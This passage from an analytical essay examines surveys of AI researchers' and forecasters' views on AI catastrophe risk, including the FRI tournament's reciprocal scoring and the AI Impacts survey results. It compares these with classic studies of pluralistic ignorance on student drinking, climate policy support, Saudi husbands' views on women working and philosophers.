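| Effective altruists: promise of work on AI and other existential risks | Average 3.84 out of 5 | Average 4.43 out of 5 |
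| Effective altruists: the movement's shift towards the long-term future was good | About 25% agreed | Over 40% would agree |

The question format makes the sizes of these errors hard to interpret. Participants in the NLP Metasurvey estimated what percentage of colleagues would agree, whereas AE Studio's respondents had to choose one position for the whole community. If 60% of a community agrees with a statement and every member knows it, all of them could reasonably answer that the community agrees. Comparing 60% with 100% would then show a 40-point error, even though nobody was wrong. AE Studio concedes that people may have read the question differently, and suggests that a future survey let them predict the full spread of answers.

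But someone who knew the community's view perfectly would not put it on the wrong side of the scale, so the results on AGI and on capabilities research are more convincing than any comparison of percentages. If most alignment researchers doubted that AGI would arrive within five years and thought that most of their colleagues expected it, they come close to meeting the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance, though they may not quite meet it because some of those who did not expect AGI may have chosen the neutral answer. However, the belief they wrongly attributed to their colleagues was more alarming than their own.

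The format also doesn't explain most of the error about existential risk. Effective altruists typically rated AI risk "somewhat promising", which is 4 on the scale. If every respondent had predicted this, the average prediction would have been 4.0 rather than 4.43. For the average to reach 4.43, at least 43% of respondents must have predicted "very promising" (5). Compression toward the middle can't explain the error either, because it would have pulled predictions down towards 3.

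These ratings are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still rate AI safety work unpromising, because they see no good way to reduce the danger or think the money would do more good in other causes.

On AGI and existential risk, respondents on the whole attributed to the community a view they did not hold themselves. AE Studio describes its findings as resembling the false-consensus effect, in which people assume that others share their opinions, but this pattern looks more like the reverse. AE Studio's explanation for the error about existential risk fits better. Effective altruists may have inferred the movement's opinions from where its money went, since the causes that received the most funding matched respondents' predictions more closely than their actual preferences, and large funders such as Open Philanthropy gave existential risk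 a high priority.

The predictions might also have looked more accurate with a different sample. On the EA Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a commenter objected that in larger surveys of the movement, members had rated AI risk almost level with global poverty and well above animal welfare, and highly engaged members had favoured causes that concern the long-term future. If AE Studio's volunteers were unusually unenthusiastic about those causes, some of their predictions may have been accurate for the movement as a whole, even though they did not match the sample's answers. Cameron Berg, one of the organisers, replied that the other surveys had worded their questions differently, and that the commenter's most recent data, collected at the same time as AE Studio's, partly agreed with its results. His reply weakens the objection but does not refute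 it. The objection also applies only to the effective altruists, so it does not explain the alignment researchers' errors.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, asked people about one another's views for a different reason. An organiser can pay forecasters for accuracy when a question will have an answer next year, but can't pay them for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100, because none of them would be alive. *Reciprocal scoring* instead scores forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts.

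*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic design. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams and reward each team according to how closely it predicts the median of another team's forecasts.

This is supposed to make honest effort the best strategy. Team A cannot see Team B's answer, but it knows that Team B consists of similar people with the same evidence and incentive. Team A's best guess at Team B's answer is therefore whatever Team A concludes after studying the question carefully. If Team B reasons the same way, neither team can do better by changing its answer alone. But both teams would also score well if they secretly agreed on a number, or if each expected the other to answer 50% without thinking, so the design needs ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Even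 with those rules, two teams that share a bias will score well when it leads them to the same wrong answer.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that compared three groups of forecasters. The first reported their beliefs without rewards, the second earned rewards for matching real outcomes, and the third earned rewards under reciprocal scoring, with instructions to predict the forecasts of a separate group of proven expert forecasters. The third group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the first's. They were slightly less accurate than the second's, but that difference was not statistically significant. However, the review points out that predicting proven experts gives people a stronger reason to look for the truth than predicting a group no better than themselves.

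FRI adapted the method for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. For questions about years after 2030, the procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Each participant gave their own forecast, such as the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. The same participant predicted what the other experts and forecasters would say.
3. The organisers compared these predictions with the forecasts that each group had actually made.
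4. Participants whose predictions came closest received the highest reciprocal scores.

If an expert guesses that the forecasters' median is 1%, a colleague guesses 0.5%, and the true median is 0.38%, the colleague scores better. The score does not depend on what either of them believes about extinction or on whether AI actually causes it. The procedure records each person's own view and their guess about others' views, and scores the guess for accuracy.

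### What the tournament found

The tournament had 169 participants. Just over half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about near-term geopolitical and economic events. The rest were experts on threats to humanity, including about 30 on AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and later joined teams that mixed the two groups. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

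The questions were much more precise than the Metasurvey's statement about a "plausible" catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, recalls that the team spent about six months on definitions. They counted any fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of people within five years as a catastrophe.

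Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives separate medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29 or 30) | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

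The experts' median forecast for extinction was almost eight times that of the superforecasters. Across the long-run questions, superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well, so the experts had no advantage in predicting their own group. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters are a small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and may have scored better because of this familiarity rather than better judgment.

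Within both groups, people who predicted others more accurately tended to give lower estimates of risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This looks like false consensus. Someone who puts extinction at 20% and guesses that others put it at 10% will badly miss both groups' medians. A tendency to guess toward the middle of the scale could have raised the proponents' guesses further.

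Reliance on one's own opinion is probably only part of the explanation. If everyone had relied on it, the best predictors should have been people whose own forecasts were close to the medians they were trying to predict. But on extinction, the best predictors in both groups gave forecasts well below both medians, so they seem to have known that other people were more worried than they were. The evidence for the experts is weak, because only five of them are in the top fifth.

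The link between good predictions and low estimates does not establish that the low estimates are right, because someone can accurately predict what others believe about AI even when those beliefs are wrong. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of the first 38 questions with known outcomes, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more severely. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%.

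### Errors where worry carries little stigma

Alignment researchers are unlikely to fear that colleagues will think less of them for taking AI risk seriously, so if hidden worry were the main source of misperception, they should have judged one another's views accurately. They were accurate about which research directions their colleagues favoured, but they misjudged their colleagues' expectations about AGI and hopes for progress. Neither they nor the effective altruists appear to have underestimated concern about AI on the items that AE Studio highlighted.

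Silence could still have contributed to the misperception if less alarmed people kept quiet. An alignment researcher who thinks AGI is decades away may hesitate to say so when employers and donors regard the problem as urgent. AE Studio did not measure what people said publicly or ask why anyone stayed silent, so its results don't rule this out. But they are evidence against the idea that misperception must come from worried people hiding their worry.

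Prominent people may also have skewed respondents' predictions of their colleagues' views. According to a language model's summary of the written comments in AE Studio's survey, some respondents complained that a few thought leaders had too much influence on a small and insular field. If those leaders expected AGI sooner than most researchers did, their prominence could have misled people even if everyone else spoke freely.

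Participants' silence about their views is less likely to explain the errors in the tournament, because the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, had participants write down their reasons, and gave them months to talk. Reputation may still have mattered. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether experts might have chosen their forecasts with prestige in mind, but notes that most of the prize money rewarded other things, including correct guesses about what others would guess. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since they had little reason to fear being proved wrong soon. If so, people can misjudge others' views even after ample opportunity to hear them.

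Machine-learning researchers may make errors that differ in size and direction from those in these two projects. Most people who publish machine-learning papers are unlike those who read LessWrong or sign up to debate human extinction for dozens of hours, and many have no professional reason to follow arguments about catastrophe. These researchers may know much less about their colleagues' views on the subject, and worry may carry more stigma among them.

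### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a wave from May and June 2026. It includes each group's forecasts but not their predictions of other panellists' answers, so it can't show whether experts now understand one another better.

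Someone who relies on the 2022 tournament to predict the two groups' views today could be misled. Experts in that tournament were far more worried about AI than superforecasters were. In 2026, FRI asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the median expert at 62%. The questions are too different to show that either group has changed its mind, but the results show that experts don't always give the higher estimate.

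In *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, CaML, a group that studies AI alignment, asked forum readers and 15 alignment researchers the same questions to compare their answers. The comparison can show where the two groups differ, but not whether either group knows what the other thinks. CaML reports that many people it spoke to had "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". These intuitions cannot all be right, so at least some people close to the field misjudge its views.

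## How pluralistic ignorance was shown in other groups

People can misjudge their colleagues for many reasons, and pluralistic ignorance is only one of them. Psychologists and economists have looked for it among students, voters and husbands, and their studies offer a standard for judging the evidence on AI researchers. A convincing demonstration needs most of the following:

1. a good measure of what members of a group privately think, from people who represent the group and answer honestly
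2. a measure of what the same kind of people believe about that group, on the same question
3. errors that mostly run in one direction, and that general habits such as compression toward the middle can't explain
4. ideally, an experiment in which correcting the error changes what people do

Without an experiment, it is hard to know whether a mistaken belief about others' views affects what people do. Someone who never speaks up may assume that others disagree because that assumption makes silence easier to justify, and they might stay silent even after learning the truth.

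### Student drinking

The classic case is drinking at universities. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies that compared students' own attitudes toward alcohol with their estimates of other students' attitudes. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with drinking on campus than the average student. This can't be true of students as a whole. If students rate their own comfort at 5 on average but place the average student at 7, their estimate is two points too high.

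Students made the same mistake about their friends, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that students see others drinking but usually can't see their discomfort with it. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) add that peers could encourage moderation as easily as excess, but on most campuses norms promote heavy drinking, which is central to many students' social identity.

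Comparing self-ratings with ratings of others has a weakness, because students may have overstated their discomfort to the psychologists, perhaps to seem responsible. Their self-ratings would then show more discomfort than their ratings of the average student, even if they judged their peers correctly.

One of the four studies followed students over a semester and found that men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while women's did not. A change like this makes pluralistic ignorance harder to detect in later surveys, because if enough people adopt the view they wrongly attribute to everyone else, their belief about others becomes correct.

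Schroeder and Prentice note that few studies of peer influence on drinking had directly tested whether perceptions of peers cause drinking. In their own experiment, they tried to correct students' beliefs about one another. Geiger and Swim write in *Climate of silence* (2016) that the experiment showed that telling people what others truly believe can reverse conformity to a mistaken norm.

### Support for climate policy

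*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) provides the clearest evidence of a large error. In spring 2021, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They took the actual figures from national polls that a Yale research programme had conducted through the same survey company, with the same policy descriptions.

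| View | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with other taxes cut by an equal amount | 67% | 37% |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| All electricity from renewable sources by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the question. This meets the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance, because a large majority held each view and respondents on average guessed that only a minority did. If respondents had simply shifted their guesses toward the middle, the guesses would have stayed above 50%. Many respondents seemed to pick round numbers, since the guesses clustered around 25% and 50%, but 75% is just as round and would have been much closer to the true figures.

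Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points on average, and people without a high-school diploma by 28. Respondents judged their own state no more accurately than the country. Politics mattered more, with an average error of 22 points among the very liberal and 33 among the very conservative. False consensus could explain that difference, but not why liberals also guessed too low.

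Sparkman and colleagues compared respondents' guesses with polls of other people rather than with the respondents' own views. This is a minor problem when both samples represent the country. The meaning of "support" in a poll is a harder problem. The description of the Green New Deal mentioned jobs, better infrastructure and clean energy, and someone who had never considered the policy could easily approve of it on the spot. Sparkman and colleagues argue that a flattering description should raise guesses as well as actual support, since both groups read the same words. But this assumes that people can tell how much a description will sway others. If respondents were thinking of how Americans argue and vote, some of the gap may reflect a difference between poll answers and political behaviour.

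The study also did not test whether the misperception keeps people quiet. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that it discourages people from discussing climate change and organising, but they base this on other research, including Geiger and Swim's.

### Willingness to discuss climate change

Geiger and Swim began with 305 students at Pennsylvania State University, none of whom doubted climate change. The students chose the graph they thought best showed how concerned other undergraduates were. Six weeks later, they imagined working on a group project in the library when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

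Students who thought most undergraduates were concerned rated their willingness to speak at −0.23 on average, compared with −0.85 among those who thought most were doubtful, a statistically significant difference. Students who thought their peers were disengaged or polarised averaged −0.40 and −0.44 respectively, and did not differ significantly from the first group. Even students who believed their peers shared their concern were therefore more likely than not to keep quiet. Beliefs about other undergraduates accounted for only about 3% of the variation in willingness to speak.

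It is also debatable which students had misjudged their peers. In the initial screening, 38% of students described themselves as concerned or very concerned, 27% as cautious and 26% as disengaged. Geiger and Swim treated the graph with most people concerned as the accurate one, which makes sense if "cautious" counts as concern. But a student who chose the graph with most people in the middle had misjudged their peers only slightly.

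Because students had not been randomly assigned their beliefs, those who expected agreement may have differed in other ways, such as being more outgoing. Geiger and Swim addressed this in a second study of 194 students, including some doubters. Students came to a classroom in groups and used electronic clickers to report how concerned they were about climate change. The experimenter then showed them one of two graphs made in advance, presenting it as the class's answers. One graph showed that most of the class was concerned, and the other showed that most was not. The students then learned that they would soon discuss climate change in small groups, and rated how willing they were to take part.

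Concerned students were more willing when the graph showed that others were concerned, and doubters were less willing by about the same amount. The researchers also told some classes that concern had been rising and others that it had been falling, but this made no difference.

In both studies, students who expected disagreement also expected to look less competent, which partly explained their reluctance, but expecting to seem less likeable did not explain it. Geiger and Swim suggest that people are afraid of appearing ignorant because the subject is scientific. AI researchers who don't specialise in safety could have a similar fear, even in a department where nobody would dislike them for being worried.

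The second study shows that people's beliefs about others' opinions can affect their willingness to speak, but it is a limited test of whether correcting those beliefs makes people more willing. Every student saw either the true graph or the false one, so there was no comparison group that saw neither. The true graph may have encouraged concerned students, or the false one may have discouraged them. The researchers also assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to each graph. Each class had 11 to 24 students, so the 194 students came from at most 17 classes, which makes the result less certain than the sample size suggests. The outcome was a rating of willingness, and the paper does not report how much anyone said in the discussion.

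Geiger and Swim also cite a 2015 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues as evidence that climate scientists underestimate concern among other scientific experts. This case is much closer to AI research. If they are right, people can misjudge how worried their colleagues are even when they work in the field and know its evidence.

### Saudi husbands and their wives' jobs

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) is the most thorough demonstration. The researchers studied whether Saudi men would let their wives work outside the home, a decision in which husbands commonly had the final say. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area and, on average, knew 15 of the others.

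The researchers took unusual care over privacy. Every other chair faced backwards so that neighbours could not see each other's screens. The men answered on their phones and identified themselves only by the last three digits of their number. The researchers had the answers without the names, which were held by local staff who never saw the answers.

Of the men surveyed, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

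The team also checked whether men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, half answered the question directly and half took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer to the sensitive item. Support was 82% with the direct question and 80% in the list experiment. Some men also guessed what others truly believed, while the rest guessed how others had answered. The two groups' guesses were nearly the same, so respondents do not seem to have expected other men to misreport their views.

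The average guess in the hotel did not meet the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance, because it correctly put supporters of women working in the majority. Compression alone could also have produced an error of this size. The line fitted to the NLP Metasurvey gives an average guess of about 63% for a view with 87% support, which is what the Saudi men guessed.

The experiment that followed makes the study convincing. A randomly chosen half of the men saw a chart of how their session had answered. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of those who had not seen the chart, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Among men who had not overestimated support, the share rose from 21% without the chart to 34% with it. Among those who had overestimated support, it was 31% without the chart and 28%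 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This pattern would be expected if the chart worked by correcting underestimates, although the difference between the two groups' responses to the chart was not statistically significant.

Three to five months later, the team telephoned the men and reached 381 whom it could match to their earlier answers. Among men who had seen the chart, 16% had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. More wives in the first group had also been interviewed, but the numbers were small, at 11 compared with 2. The share of wives employed outside the home did not differ significantly, at 9% compared with 7%. All of these figures come from the husbands' reports.

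The men who had seen the chart also still believed that more of their neighbours supported women's work, at 57% compared with 44% among the men who had not seen it. So when asked about their neighbourhood in general, the men who had not seen the chart did tend to think that supporters were a minority.

Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart. The effect could therefore partly reflect opponents who changed their minds on learning that they were outnumbered, rather than men acting on views they already held. However, most of the men had supported women working from the start, and the effect was the same size among these supporters alone.

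A second experiment involved 291 women whom a Saudi survey company was recruiting for a day's work. They could interview people by telephone from home, or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Of these women, 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others. The company's records show that 27% of the women who were told and 15% of the others turned up. The experiment shows that perceived approval matters, but it corrected women's beliefs about men rather than a group's beliefs about itself.

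In 2020 the team surveyed another 703 men about how often they discussed women's work with male friends and relatives. Those who discussed it very often guessed that 80% of men supported it, close to the actual 84%. Those who discussed it very rarely guessed 44%. They may have been uninformed because they seldom talked about it, but Bursztyn and colleagues point out that men may also avoid the subject because they expect disapproval.

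*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirms the underestimation among both men and women, but finds markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. People can apparently underestimate support for women's right to work without making the same error about closely related opinions, so a finding about one survey question may not apply to a related one.

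### Philosophers

A group can also misjudge itself when its members have little reason to hide their views. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports a survey of professional philosophers on 30 central issues in philosophy, such as whether abstract objects like numbers exist. In an accompanying metasurvey, philosophers predicted their colleagues' answers. According to PhilPapers, which ran the project, the average prediction was off by 20 points or more on many questions. Bourget and Chalmers conclude that philosophers have "quite inaccurate beliefs" about the views of their profession.

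Few philosophers have reason to fear for their reputation if they admit to believing in abstract objects, since a large part of their job is defending positions on such questions under their own names. Their errors in predicting colleagues' views must therefore come mostly from something other than suppressed opinion. A philosopher who works on ethics may not know what most colleagues think about numbers, and may rely on the few authors everyone reads or on what their teachers believed decades ago. Some may not have tried very hard. The organisers considered a prize for the most accurate predictions but decided against it because they did not want to encourage uninformed guesses.

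If philosophers can be this wrong about one another without any pressure to keep quiet, AI researchers' inaccurate predictions are not evidence of pressure. Comparing errors across questions would be more informative. If fear of colleagues' disapproval causes the errors, predictions should be worst for opinions that are risky to express. The NLP Metasurvey does not show this pattern for catastrophe. Respondents predicted their colleagues' answers about catastrophe almost exactly but were badly wrong about scaling and benchmarks.

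In a 2022 review of research on misperceptions, Bursztyn and the economist David Yang found that people misjudge others on a wide range of subjects, which suggests that philosophers are not unusual. People tended to err in the same direction, and they judged members of their own group more accurately than outsiders. The review also found evidence of false consensus. Since such errors are common, finding one among AI researchers would not be surprising, and its direction and consequences would matter more than its existence.

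### How the evidence on AI researchers compares

AI researchers' private views are the best-measured part of the evidence, although the main surveys did less than the Saudi study to protect anonymity and check whether people answered honestly. It is also less certain that their samples are representative. The Saudi team could compare its results with a nationally representative survey from 2010–2011, in which 79% of men in the same age group supported women working. No comparable benchmark exists for AI researchers.

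Among the main surveys, only the NLP Metasurvey meets the second requirement on the question of catastrophe, and it covers only one branch of AI in 2022. No survey seems to have measured this among staff at the leading AI companies, where the pressures on speech are probably different.

No study has shown that researchers consistently underestimate how concerned their colleagues are. NLP researchers' average prediction was accurate, and safety researchers mostly overestimated their colleagues' concern. These results don't rule out underestimation among machine-learning researchers in general.

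No study appears to have tested whether AI researchers' beliefs about their colleagues affect what they say. Even a simple version of Geiger and Swim's first study would help. AI researchers would estimate how many of their colleagues are concerned about catastrophic risk, then rate how willing they would be to raise the subject in a talk or at a departmental lunch.

No one has run a correction experiment with AI researchers. A team could ask several thousand of them for their own views and their predictions of other researchers' views, show the actual results to a random half, and then invite everyone to speak under their own name, such as by signing a statement or joining a public panel. Some months later, the team could check whether they had spoken about the risk in public.

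The analysis would have to separate people who guessed too low from those who guessed too high, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. If predictions are accurate on average but vary widely, the same figure will encourage some researchers and discourage others, and the overall effect could be close to zero even if perceived opinion matters a great deal. Showing researchers the figure also might not get many more of them to speak. Most of the Saudi men who saw the chart still took the gift card. And if only 36% of a field is concerned, concerned researchers who see an accurate figure will learn that they are in the minority, which made people less willing to talk in Geiger and Swim's experiment.

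## The AI Impacts surveys and who answered them

The best-known figures on what AI researchers privately think about catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. After the 2023 survey, many news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. How much we can learn about the field from these surveys depends on the questions and on whether the researchers who replied resemble the much larger number who did not.

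### Four editions since 2016

| Edition | Invited authors had published at | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two venues | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | Not asked |
| 2022 | Two venues | 738 | About 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added ICLR, another machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI; and JMLR, a journal. It tries to reach every author whose contact details it can find, so a doctoral student with one co-authored paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the new and original venues held similar opinions, so adding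 venues probably did not change the results much.

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the other 18,459 recipients, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. As a share of the roughly 21,800 names on the original list, the rate is about 13%.

Grace describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025 to answer critics. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid people about $50, which they could take as a gift card, prepaid card or charity donation. It also had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the questions. The other editions used much the same procedure.

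The 2023 survey was confidential but not strictly anonymous. AI Impacts used respondents' IP addresses to identify their countries, which determined how it could pay them. Respondents who feared exposure could have skipped the sensitive questions, but hardly anyone did. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Respondents could also have protected themselves by entering a number that sounded respectable, so the high response rate doesn't rule out cautious answers.

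### How the wording changed the answers

The oldest risk question asks how likely advanced AI is to turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" for humanity in the long run. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that another team, Zhang and colleagues, got a median of 2% with a similar question.

Since 2022 the survey has also asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent sees one version of this question, which AI Impacts assigns at random. There were three versions in 2023:

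| Cause named in the question | Time limit | People who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | About 660 | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | About 660 | 5% |

On the first version, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Ten people who answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 25, 40 and 70% would produce almost the same result, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%. Headlines that report the median as what "researchers think" leave out this spread. Four of the ten put the chance at 10% or more, as did 38% to 51% of the survey's respondents, depending on the question. The 51% must come from the question about control, the only one with a median as high as 10%.

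The answers to the first two versions are inconsistent. Extinction caused by AI systems that humans cannot control is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had divided them at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Perhaps naming a way for the disaster to happen made it easier to imagine.

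AI Impacts draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same medians. It argues that if the typical answer is at least 5% for extinction within a century, and at least 5% for extinction through loss of control, then the typical estimate of the overall risk should be at least 5% too. This is a fair argument that the median doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But it gives no reason to prefer 5% to 10%, and the share of researchers above a 10% threshold can change by more than ten percentage points depending on which question is reported.

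Wording had a much larger effect when the survey asked about timing. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by about 70 years, but they note that the questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them.

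The answer format also mattered. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The risk medians look fairly steady by comparison, but they come from very similar questions, all of which mention human extinction and require a percentage as the answer.

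A less similar format might have changed the answers far more. In the case mentioned earlier, estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The people who gave the tiny estimates had first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Some critics conclude that a researcher who types "5%" may really mean a tiny probability.

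AI Impacts doubts that the 5% figure comes from clumsy attempts to enter a tiny number. Someone with 0.0001% in mind would naturally type 0 or 1, and many respondents gave answers far above 5%, which are even harder to explain this way. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, although they had more opportunity to compare AI with other rare dangers. These arguments make widespread typing errors an unlikely explanation for the 5%, but they don't show that respondents had a probability in mind before they were asked for one.

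It is also unclear what outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts added the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but humanity has effectively lost everything. Grace concedes that this leaves the probability of literal extinction unknown. Extinction may be only a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. She also accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction", as many headlines did, can mislead.

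### Optimists who see a serious risk

Public optimism about AI is poor evidence that a person sees little danger. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to do every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is about a third of all respondents.

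A researcher in this third can honestly tell a journalist that AI will probably do a great deal of good and also give a 5% or 10% chance of disaster on a confidential form. Part of the apparent gap between private and public views may therefore come from the questions people are asked. Journalists may ask what researchers expect to happen, while AI Impacts asks how likely the worst outcome is.

### The results from December 2024

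*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the fourth edition of its survey, came out in September 2026, about 21 months after the researchers answered. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean was 18.2% across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered. About 51% gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. These are the latest figures in the series, but they predate almost two years of rapid progress in AI and the security incidents of summer 2026.

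The median on the general question doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. Medians jump like this when people favour round numbers. If two of the ten imaginary respondents above had said 10% instead of 5%, their median would also have doubled, while their mean would have risen by only one point. The results suggest a modest increase in concern that happened to move the median from one popular answer to the next.

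Even a modest increase may partly reflect who replied. Suppose that in 2023, 15 of every 100 people invited answered, and six of them were concerned, meaning that they gave at least a 10% chance. In 2024, about ten of every 100 answered, and about five of them were concerned. Concerned respondents would have fallen from six to about five per 100 invitations, and unconcerned ones from nine to about five. The concerned share would then have risen from 40% to about 50% even if nobody had changed their mind, provided that unconcerned people had stopped replying at a higher rate.

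There is no direct evidence that this happened, and other answers suggest that opinions did change. The expected date for machines that can do every task moved from 2047 to 2042. Support for a "much slower" pace of AI development rose from 5% to 9%. A change in who replied could also have produced these shifts, but a real change in opinion seems likely after another year of fast progress.

Respondents to the 2024 edition also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. These ratings provide a rough check on the probability questions because they did not require a percentage. Forty-six percent said powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same of AI that causes a disaster. Both shares are close to the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, so the finding that roughly half of respondents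 are concerned does not seem to depend on the percentage format. Respondents agreed more about nearer problems, with 83% saying that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved this level of concern.

When AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A researcher may therefore see a substantial chance of catastrophe and still refuse to sign a letter calling for a slowdown, simply because they disagree with slowing down. By contrast, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety.

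### What the surveys asked about colleagues

No edition appears to have asked respondents to predict their colleagues' estimates of risk. The surveys therefore cannot show that researchers misjudge one another's concern, and the 38% to 51% is not proof of pluralistic ignorance.

In the nearest item, from 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

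These answers are hard to check against the facts. The question did not ask whether the typical researcher expected such machines sooner or later than the respondent did, so nobody can tell whether people erred in a particular direction. The forecasts varied widely, which makes 10% look low. Some people with unusual forecasts may have assumed that their views were normal, as the false-consensus effect would predict. But "a lot" has no fixed meaning, and where forecasts range over many decades, a person might consider a difference of 15 years moderate.

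AI Impacts already assigns some questions to random subsets of respondents, so a future survey could ask a few hundred of them to predict the others' median estimate of risk without making the survey longer for everyone else.

### The dispute over how many people answered

Critics of the surveys have sometimes confused the complaint that very few people answered the questions about extinction with the complaint that the people who answered were unusual.

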